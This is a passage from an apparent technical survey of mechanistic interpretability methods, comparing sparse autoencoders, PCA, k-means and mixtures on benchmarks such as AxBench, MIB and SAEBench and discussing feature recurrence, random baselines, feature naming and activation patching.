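Components can reconstruct activations accurately and still be useless for anything else. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether single directions could detect a named concept in a text and steer a model towards it. The tests used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the supervised methods could learn from 72 responses that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma.

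The detection test included near misses, in which a word related to the concept appeared in a different sense. In the steering test, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that mentioned the concept constantly but ignored the instruction scored badly.

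Prompting was the best steering method, followed by fine-tuning. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept was among the best detection methods. SAEs were not competitive on either test. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, the strongest single-direction method overall, which uses labelled examples to learn one direction for both detection and steering.

The SAEs were at a disadvantage because they relied on automatic descriptions of their features. The list of concepts came from those same descriptions, so a feature with a wrong description could fail a test for a concept it had never represented. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the features in *Steering LLMs?*, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. Some of the original shortfall therefore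 came from difficulty finding and naming the right features rather than from a lack of useful directions. Because it depends on supervision, however, this result doesn't show what an SAE can do without labels.

*AxBench* also provides little evidence about unsupervised PCA. Its PCA baseline used only texts that contained the concept and took the first component after subtracting their mean. Subtracting the mean can remove the concept, as with task A alone in the toy data. Another baseline ran PCA on the differences between random pairs of activations drawn from texts with and without the concept, which keeps the contrast between the two sets.

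Shafran and colleagues adapted the steering test to compare mixtures with SAEs, using 250 regions or features from each layer. They had the models continue the words "I think that", tried 15 steering strengths, and kept the best score for each region or feature. In Gemma-2-2B, the median score for regions was about twice that for SAE features. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. ReFT-r1 and prompting did better than either. Regions scored higher because steering with them expressed the concept more strongly, since their fluency scores were lower in Gemma (0.84–0.90, compared with 0.97–1.00 for SAE features).

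The medians are not a like-for-like comparison, because each region or feature was scored on producing the concept in its own description, and those concepts could differ between the two methods. Regions that cover a single word or a broad theme may have easier targets. The descriptions also came from different procedures, and a better description makes a high score easier to get. In a smaller test of 100 regions and 100 SAE features at layer 18 of Gemma, the regions' lead was much narrower, with mean scores of 0.24 for regions and 0.195 for features. Both are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

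The same problem of unequal units affects Shafran and colleagues' measure of interpretability. They split 50 activations with each method and measured what share of the total length belonged to parts with a clear meaning in context. The average was 96% for the mixture and 29% for the SAEs. But a mixture splits an activation into only two parts, and the centre includes any background that all the regions share. In the toy data, the centre (7, 1, 1) is five times as long as the local offset, mainly because of the 7. If an annotator could name what distinguishes that region, the measure would count the whole 7 as interpretable. An SAE can put this background in its offset, which the measure leaves out.

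### Locating the information behind an answer

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests whether components hold a particular intermediate value in a computation. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. To test the components thought to hold the carry, the benchmark runs the model on the first sum but replaces their values with those from the second. If those components hold the carry and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer. The benchmark uses only prompts that the model answers correctly without a swap.

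Every method in the table below needs labels. PCA and SAEs supply the components, but a mask trained on the predicted answers selects which ones to swap. The mask can also select from the activation's own coordinates. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses the same supervision to learn a new subspace. Shafran and colleagues added the mixture, using a version of the mask. The table gives each method's score at its best layer. The scores for addition and ARC, a set of science questions, come from *MIB*, and the others come from Shafran and colleagues.

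| Model and information | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Own coordinates | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B: answer position, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B: answer position, ARC | 81 | 70 | – | 80 | 88 |
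| Gemma-2-2B: carry in addition | 44 | 44 | – | 43 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: answer position, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: answer position, ARC | 83 | 67 | – | 82 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: carry in addition | 56 | 55 | – | 58 | 65 |

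PCA beat the SAEs by 9 to 16 points at locating the position of the right answer, even though SAEs reconstruct activations much better. The two methods scored about the same on the carry and within four points on facts about places. Selecting from the activation's own coordinates did at least as well as SAEs in most rows, so the SAEs' learned directions often gave no advantage here.

The mixture beat both PCA and the SAEs on all six facts about places. However, Shafran and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own prompts, with 25 to 250 regions, and reported the best of several settings, while the SAEs were public ones trained on general text. As a control, a single factor analyser, which has no separate regions, scored just as well on these facts, so the regions were not the reason for the mixture's success. On multiple choice, the single analyser reached only 35% in both models, so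 separate regions helped there.

Reporting only the best layer can also reverse a ranking. On multiple choice in Llama, the SAE beat PCA at every layer from 0 to 16, while PCA won at 13 of the 15 later layers. PCA scored higher at its best layer than the SAE did at its own, but the SAE had the higher average across all 32 layers (57% against 53%). A study of a single layer could favor either method, since the SAE led 61% to 45% at layer 10 and PCA led 74% to 64% at layer 24.

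The methods in the table all use directions or subspaces, except for the mixture's choice of region and the rule that activates SAE features. This may limit their scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought substantial improvements in a competition based on the benchmark.

### How noisy the benchmarks are

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs with each other. It includes tests of concept detection, how well features separate related concepts, and whether a written description predicts when a feature fires. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, its main result is that SAEs with a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction don't reliably do better on these tests.

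Part of the reason may be that some of the tests are poor. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. Any difference between the five scores is therefore noise. If s is their standard deviation, the scores of two SAEs, each run once, must differ by about 3.93s before we can be 95% confident that the SAEs differ.

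| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Detecting concepts with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Changing a chosen fact about an entity | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Disrupting one classifier but not related ones, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

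In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. A more basic problem with the last two tests is that SAEs scored lower as they trained when the tests used 500 features. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. When the test of removing a misleading cue used many features at once, it gave lower scores to SAEs that had recovered more of the true features.

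Even low-noise tests may fail to separate SAEs that are nearly alike. Chanin trained four variants of one type of SAE, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from seed and checkpoint noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several popular tests, a different variant scored best for each seed. Different measures' rankings of four very different SAEs correlated moderately (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but their rankings of the four similar ones hardly correlated at all (0.08).

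These thresholds apply to SAEBench and can't be transferred directly to *MIB*, which scores its swaps differently, but they are still a reason to be cautious about small gaps. Without repeated runs, the 0.2-point gap between PCA and the SAE on languages in Llama can't be distinguished from noise, and neither can most of the other gaps of a few points. PCA's advantage on answer positions is large and appears in two models and two datasets, so noise probably doesn't explain it.

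### Three methods on the same Reddit posts

The choice of method may matter less when the goal is to find the main topics in a set of texts. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used embeddings from a separate model rather than activations from inside ChatGPT. Each embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole post, so the analysis avoids the differences between token positions that complicate work on the residual stream.

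Their main analysis used a small SAE with 128 features, four of them active on each post. For comparison, they ran k-means with 128 clusters and PCA with 64 components, counting the positive and negative ends of each component as separate features. They matched features from different methods if those features responded to similar posts.

| Compared with the SAE | One-to-one matches | SAE features split or merged | SAE features with no match |
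|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 83 | 39 | 6 |
| PCA | 76 | 42 | 10 |

Features central to the conclusions, such as posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, appeared with all three methods, which is useful evidence that the topics are not peculiar to SAEs. The match counts are weaker evidence, because two features counted as a match if they were more similar than in shuffled data, and with so many posts even a weak resemblance can pass that test. About a third of the SAE features corresponded to several features in the other method, or shared a match with other SAE features, so the methods agreed more about which topics existed than about the boundaries between them.

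### Why the rankings differ

*AxBench* requires one direction per concept, whereas the mask in *MIB* can select any number of components. This matters for concepts like answer position, because four positions can differ along three independent directions, and a single direction can represent them fully only if they lie along a line. PCA and DAS can supply a whole subspace. An SAE might split the same subspace between dozens of features, as it did with the months, and the mask would then have to select all of them.

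Swapping SAE features also misses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the error contains some of the information about the answer's position, that part is not swapped, and the model receives a mixture of the two positions. PCA has no such error if the mask can choose from all the components, which may be why it can do better in *MIB*. It needs far more components for a good reconstruction, but a localisation test may not limit their number as a reconstruction test does.

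The training data probably matters too. *MIB* fits methods that need it, such as PCA, on the task's training prompts, but it uses pretrained SAEs. The position of the right answer varies across multiple-choice prompts, so PCA is likely to give it a prominent component. Multiple-choice questions are rare in general text, so an SAE with a limited dictionary is unlikely to devote features to them. Training an SAE on the same prompts would show how much of PCA's advantage comes from the data.

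These results don't support a general ranking of the methods. SAEs are clearly better than PCA for compact reconstruction of the content. PCA fitted to the task's prompts takes much less compute and is a strong starting point for locating a variable that takes several values, if labels are available to select the components. A supervised direction is usually better than an unsupervised one when there are enough labelled examples of a single concept.

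### A test of separation

None of these studies scores all four methods on how well they separate shared from task-linked parts. Delisle and Tan's reconstruction test leaves out k-means and mixtures, while Shafran and colleagues' test leaves out PCA and does not remove PC1. SAEBench compares only SAEs. *MIB* comes closest, because a swap can fail if the selected components carry other information that affects the answer. But *MIB* would not penalise a component for containing background that is identical in both prompts, since swapping equal values has no effect.

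One could test separation by combining every task with every background equally often, as in the toy data. The variance of each component's scores then splits into parts due to the task, the background and their interaction. In the toy data, all of PC1's variance would come from the background and all of PC2's from the task. With four k-means clusters, each cluster contains a single combination, so the variance of its membership would split equally among the three parts.

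However, the scores alone are not enough. In the SAE dictionary with the background folded into its task features, the feature (7, 2, 0) is active on both task A activations and neither task B activation, so the task would account for all the variance in its amount. Yet 92% of the feature's squared length lies along the background axis, so removing it would remove a background of 7 along with the task component of 2. The test would therefore have to examine what each component adds to the activation as well as when it is active.

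For mixtures, one would have to compare the local offsets as vectors in activation space, because the same offset can have a positive local coordinate in one region and a negative one in another. Suppose each of two regions represents one background, and a positive coordinate means task A in the first region and task B in the second. The coordinates would seem to depend only on the combination of task and background, even though the offset for task A is (0, 1, −1) in both regions.

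## Would the component be found again, and does it beat a random one?

A component that separates a task from its background in one analysis may be an accident of that analysis. Before anyone interprets it, it should *recur*, meaning that a very similar component appears when someone repeats the analysis with a new seed, a new sample or slightly different settings. It should also beat a *random baseline*, which comes from running the same procedure with something essential randomised, such as the data, the dictionary or the language model. Recurrence alone is not enough, because PCA produces a similar arch from every new random walk.

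### What recurrence depends on

PCA doesn't depend on a random seed, but a new sample can rotate components whose variances are close. In the earlier example, with 1,000 independent draws and variances of 2 and 1.9, the typical rotation was around 35°. If a third component had a variance of 0.5, the plane of the first two would tilt towards it by only about 1°, so the plane could recur even if neither component did.

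The split that k-means finds depends on its starting centres. On the toy data, a third of the possible starts led to the worse split, so two runs with random starts would agree only five times in nine. If each run keeps the best of ten starts, the two will almost always agree, because the chance that all ten starts in a run miss the better split is 1 in 59,049. But more restarts don't help choose between two splits with the same error, as in the whitened toy data.

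SAE training can also end at many different solutions, depending on the random starting weights. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that, as the data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it will approach the same features as one trained on all of it, if four conditions hold. Both SAEs must have the same objective, both samples must represent the same population, training must get close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features, apart from their order. The last condition fails if a component needs several dimensions and different sets of axes for them score equally well on the objective. In that case, more data reduces sampling error but can't determine which set of axes training finds.

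### How many SAE features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs one to one, maximizing average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

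In a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features per SAE, 42% of the features were shared. In Llama-3-8B, with 131,072 features per SAE, only 30% were shared. Training more SAEs slowly raised the share of features that had a partner. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no partner in any of the other eight.

The 0.7 threshold is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a similarity of about 0.15. But the threshold allows large differences, since a direction that barely passes has only about half of its squared length along its partner.

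Unmatched features can also look convincing. One was described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and that description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. But its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was only about 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, enough to estimate how often each feature recurs. For each feature, they counted the other runs that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. The average feature recurred in about 75% of runs. Around half of the features were *stable*, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and 8–10% were *unstable*, recurring in at most 5%.

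These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's lower figures because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, required only the decoder directions to match, and studied a different model and a different part of the network. When they quadrupled the dictionary size, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Longer training improved stability in both studies, but in GPT-2 the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

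The sparsity rule matters too, as these results for layer 7 of GPT-2 show:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

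The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible features and the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features, although it used more features per token.

Unstable features usually matter less than stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned a "substring" more than three times as often. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The tiles that Delisle and Tan found are an exception, because PC1 puts unstable features at the top of the importance ranking.

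A dictionary can score well on benchmarks while many of its features would still change with more training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on small samples and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. With an L1 penalty, the shares were 28%, 41% and 47%. Yet with only 5 million tokens, reconstruction and single-feature concept detection were already close to the reference's.

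These figures may overstate recurrence. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' three described matched pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. Their main results also include no comparison between two full-size runs with different seeds, so it is unclear how close 29% is to the highest value one could expect.

### Is the subspace the right unit?

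Even when individual features don't recur in other runs, the space they span may recur. Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best captured the unstable features of one run, and it captured those of other runs nearly as well. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions. It worked about as well on other runs as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.73 for features that never recurred, compared with below 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable. The unstable features therefore occupy a particular region of activation space, which is divided into different features in each run.

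Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane recurred in only about 25% of runs. Even so, the subspaces that different runs learned for the plane were more alike than expected by chance. The experiment shows that crowding into a small subspace can make features unstable, but they caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

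In GPT-2, the shared region is large. Its effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the directions spread over, is 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of a typical direction's squared length, so overlap between runs is weaker evidence here than it would be for a two-dimensional subspace. Recurrence also gets easier as the subspace grows, and the full 768-dimensional space recurs every time even though it is useless as a component.

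The best unit is therefore the smallest one that recurs. That is a single direction for about half of the features in these GPT-2 SAEs, and probably a subspace of a few dimensions for a structure like the ring of months. Claims about a subspace should rest on quantities that don't depend on the choice of axes, such as how much of an activation lies inside it or how removing it changes the output. The unstable features of GPT-2 don't yet have a unit like this, because nobody has split their shared region into small, reproducible parts.

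Another option is to build a dictionary from features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible. After brief tuning, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It scored slightly higher at detecting a concept with one feature (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly lower at disrupting one classifier but not related ones (0.090 against 0.107). The method requires training several SAEs, and the tuning made some features less reproducible.

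### Recovering features that are known in advance

The same mistake could occur in every run, so recurrence doesn't prove that a component is one of the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined an average of 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions. The four types were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. All four had the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

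When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a close match (similarity above 0.8) for only three of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

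The percentages in the second version are low partly because most of the features were rare. Their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 7–9% of features account for about 50–59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The SAEs mostly recovered the common features, so TopK did better than 43% suggests. The other types still missed features responsible for 40–50% of the activity, and the variance explained didn't reveal this. They also failed when all features were equally common, which rarity can't explain.

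TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, because TopK and BatchTopK had almost identical recurrence rates on GPT-2. The advantage also held on a more structured artificial benchmark, where TopK recovered features best, with an average best similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK.

### Dictionaries with frozen random weights

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose weights were partly random. In the *frozen decoder*, each feature's direction is random and fixed, and the encoder learns when to activate it. In the *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training sets its threshold and direction. The *soft-frozen decoder* trains each direction but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

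At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. For probing (detecting a concept with one feature), the best baseline scored 0.69 and the SAE scored 0.72. For editing a fact about an entity, the best baseline scored 0.73 and the SAE scored 0.72. No single baseline was best on all three measures. The scores are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK.

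| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The metrics may be too weak to detect good features, or the features may be little better than random. Korznikov and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs.

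Both decoder baselines are less random than they sound, because their encoders are fully trained. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and interpretability and probing scores depend on that. The frozen encoder is a better control for these tests, and it did worse. Its probing score was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, and only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

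The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to that start, while the best of 73,728 random directions, the number in these dictionaries, would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter minimum similarity to the start, 0.95, which lowers the maximum similarity to such a target from 0.6 to about 0.3. But probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so neither score depends much on how far the directions have moved.

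The editing test has a high floor as well. Its score is the average of two parts, whether the edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One failed baseline on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and had chance-level probing accuracy, but scored 0.485 for editing. Trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 in that model and at layer 19 of Gemma, which is too close to 0.5 for these comparisons to provide much information. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored well above the floor, and the soft-frozen decoder matched it.

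Across all settings, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

Recurrence across training runs is evidence that the features are better than these scores suggest. At the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 48% of the features in dictionaries of 65,536 were stable. If two runs moved unrelated random directions towards the same target but kept a similarity of 0.8 to each start, the results would have a similarity of only about 0.36. Stable features must therefore have moved much further from their starts. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different SAE types and sparsity levels, but it suggests that training finds reproducible structure in about half of the dictionary and that the usual scores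 barely reflect it. The harsher reading is still possible for a feature supported only by a good description.

### Untrained models and untrained dictionaries

Randomising the language model instead of the dictionary tests whether a result depends on anything the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers can still produce features with plausible automatically generated descriptions. One likely reason is that an untrained network still gives each word a characteristic vector, so a feature can respond to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing.

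Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Features from the random copy could still get high description scores, but the share of stable features was much smaller. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained model from the random copy, which descriptions alone would not have done reliably.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) examines a system that uses SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the outcomes of clinical trials from their protocols. It compares the SAE with a random dictionary of the same size (65,536 features) with no training, and with the activation's own coordinates. One test used half of the labelled trials to find the single feature that best detected each of 167 clinical attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy. An attribute counted as detected if that feature had an F1 score above 0.5 on the other half. In the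 naming tests, one language model named a feature, and another used only that name to pick out the passages where the feature was active. The harder version included passages where the feature was only weakly active.

| Test | SAE | Random dictionary | Own coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes detected, out of 167 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Names that passed the standard test | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names that passed the harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |

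The trained SAE beat the random dictionary by about two to one on the easier test and about six to one on the harder one. This supports the view that weak metrics explain part of Korznikov and colleagues' results, although Shen tested only one SAE, at one layer, on medical text. Outcome predictions were about as accurate with the random dictionary as with the SAE, so their accuracy does not show that the SAE's features are meaningful.

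A search with labels detected 19 attributes in the random dictionary, even though none of its features were learned. Anyone who uses labels to choose a task-linked feature should therefore run the same search on a random dictionary of the same size, then check whether the chosen feature also appears in SAEs trained with other seeds.

Any background the directions share should be removed before that last check. Otherwise, unrelated features can pass the similarity threshold, as could happen with Venhoff and colleagues' nearly parallel directions.

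## What naming a component claims about the model

A component can recur in every run, beat a random baseline and still have the wrong name. Researchers usually get from a component to a claim about the model in five steps:

1. The texts on which the component is most active look alike.
2. The researchers name the component after what those texts share.
3. The name predicts where the component is active in new text.
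4. Removing or adding the component changes the model's behaviour as the name suggests.
5. The researchers conclude that the model represents the concept and uses it.

Every step needs its own evidence, because each can succeed while the next one fails.

### Strong examples and the names that fit them

A feature's strongest examples may be unlike the rest. Suppose an SAE feature is active on 100,000 tokens. Its strength averages 10 on 1,000 of them, all names of weekdays, and 5 on the other 99,000, which have nothing to do with weekdays. If the strengths in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the 20 strongest examples will almost certainly all be weekdays, even though weekdays make up only 1% of the tokens. Sampling from the whole range of strengths would reveal the other 99%.

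The choice of texts matters too. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a single neuron's top examples can suggest conflicting interpretations in different datasets (cited in Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). However, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that many SAE features are active on only one token or a few. For those features, the strongest examples are probably typical.

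Even typical examples can fit several names. If a feature is active on the word "wait" in solutions where the writer corrects a mistake, one could call it "the word 'wait'", "self-correction" or "reasoning". Telling which name fits requires texts where one of these appears without the others, and the dataset may not contain any.

### Scoring a name on new text

Language models write and score most names, because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features. In *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model reads a proposed explanation and predicts how active the feature is on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests in 2024 that take less. In *detection*, the language model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*,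 it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. A common score for both is the AUROC, the chance that a correct example gets a higher rating than an incorrect one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

A name can score well and still be much too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on numbers in legal documents, which make up 0.1% of all tokens, but it is named "numbers", which covers 1%. In a test with equally many active and randomly chosen inactive tokens, predictions based on the name are right 99.5% of the time. In ordinary text, nine out of ten tokens that fit the name don't activate the feature. A better test would include near misses, such as numbers in recipes.

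A name can also score well because the feature responds to a particular word. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of different sizes and on copies with random weights. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more clearly in small models. The scores fell almost to chance when every occurrence of a token had a new random embedding. This supports the earlier explanation that an untrained network only needs to give each token a consistent vector for its features to score well, and it fits the high interpretability scores that Korznikov and colleagues found for partly random dictionaries.

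Heap and colleagues suggest also measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. This spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. A low spread is a useful warning, but a high spread doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because features also had a high spread when the embeddings were new each time.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

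Removing a component means replacing its value, and the replacement determines what the experiment tests. The table shows three possible replacements for the toy data's background coordinate, which is always 7 or 13.

| Replacement | New value | Average squared change | What a worse output could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 109 | The model needs the constant part or the variation, or can't handle the unfamiliar activation |
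| Mean | 10 | 9 | The model needs the variation |
| Resampled from another example | 7 or 13 | 18 | The model needs the value that belongs to this example |

A background of zero is far outside the range the model produces, so later layers may fail for reasons unrelated to the component's name. The mean, 10, is much closer, although the background never takes that value either. Resampling uses only real values but can combine them in ways that never occur. For example, copying the second coordinate of (7, 2, 0) into (7, 0, 2) gives (7, 2, 2), which contains both tasks.

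Zero is often a normal value for a single SAE feature, since most features are inactive on most tokens. But removing one of two tiles that cancel each other produces an unnatural activation. Ablation can also miss a component that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that normally inactive parts of a model can take over when another part is missing.

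Editing the component also has to change the output in the way its name implies. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features linked to wrong answers in two Gemma 3 models, using eight multiple-choice datasets. Classifiers using SAE features at the end of the prompt distinguished wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.72. The researchers then screened out features that seemed to track the option letter, the prompt template, the order of the answers or text properties such as length. They edited the remaining features one at a time, by setting them to zero or a mean value, or by strengthening them.

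Editing the selected features in the question or the options changed the gap between the scores of the right answer and the strongest wrong one by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.146 for random active features. But in 41,280 edits, changing the selected features corrected 35 answers and spoiled 36. It is fair to say that such features help predict errors, but not that they cause them.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

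Resampling is also called *activation patching*, particularly when the researcher chooses the other example and predicts what the output should become. When a patch changes only one direction, the prediction can be correct for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x). The network then adds the third coordinate to twice the second, so its output is x. Only the third coordinate passes x to the output. The first changes with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

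An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second into the first along (1, 1, 0)/√2 splits the first coordinate's difference of 4 equally between the first two coordinates, so the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The patch seems to have located the signal, even though it left the third coordinate unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2. Patching it seemed to change the model's information about the order of two names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They called this an interpretability illusion.

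Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. The test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that the next layer of weights ignores and checks whether the patch still works. When Wu and colleagues applied this to the third coordinate, which carries the signal, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right direction. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, does better on the same test, with an output of 2.6. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 gives 5 for both directions, so the test can't identify the right one in this network with or without rescaling.

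Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because patching the feed-forward directions switched the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time. They would see better-supported cases as discoveries about how the network could work, not as illusions.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests comparing a direction's effect with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the tiny network, the whole patch raises the output by 4, which is the sum of 4 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, −4 along (1, −1, 0)/√2, and 4 along the third coordinate. Patching only one of the first two directions produces an effect that the other would normally cancel.

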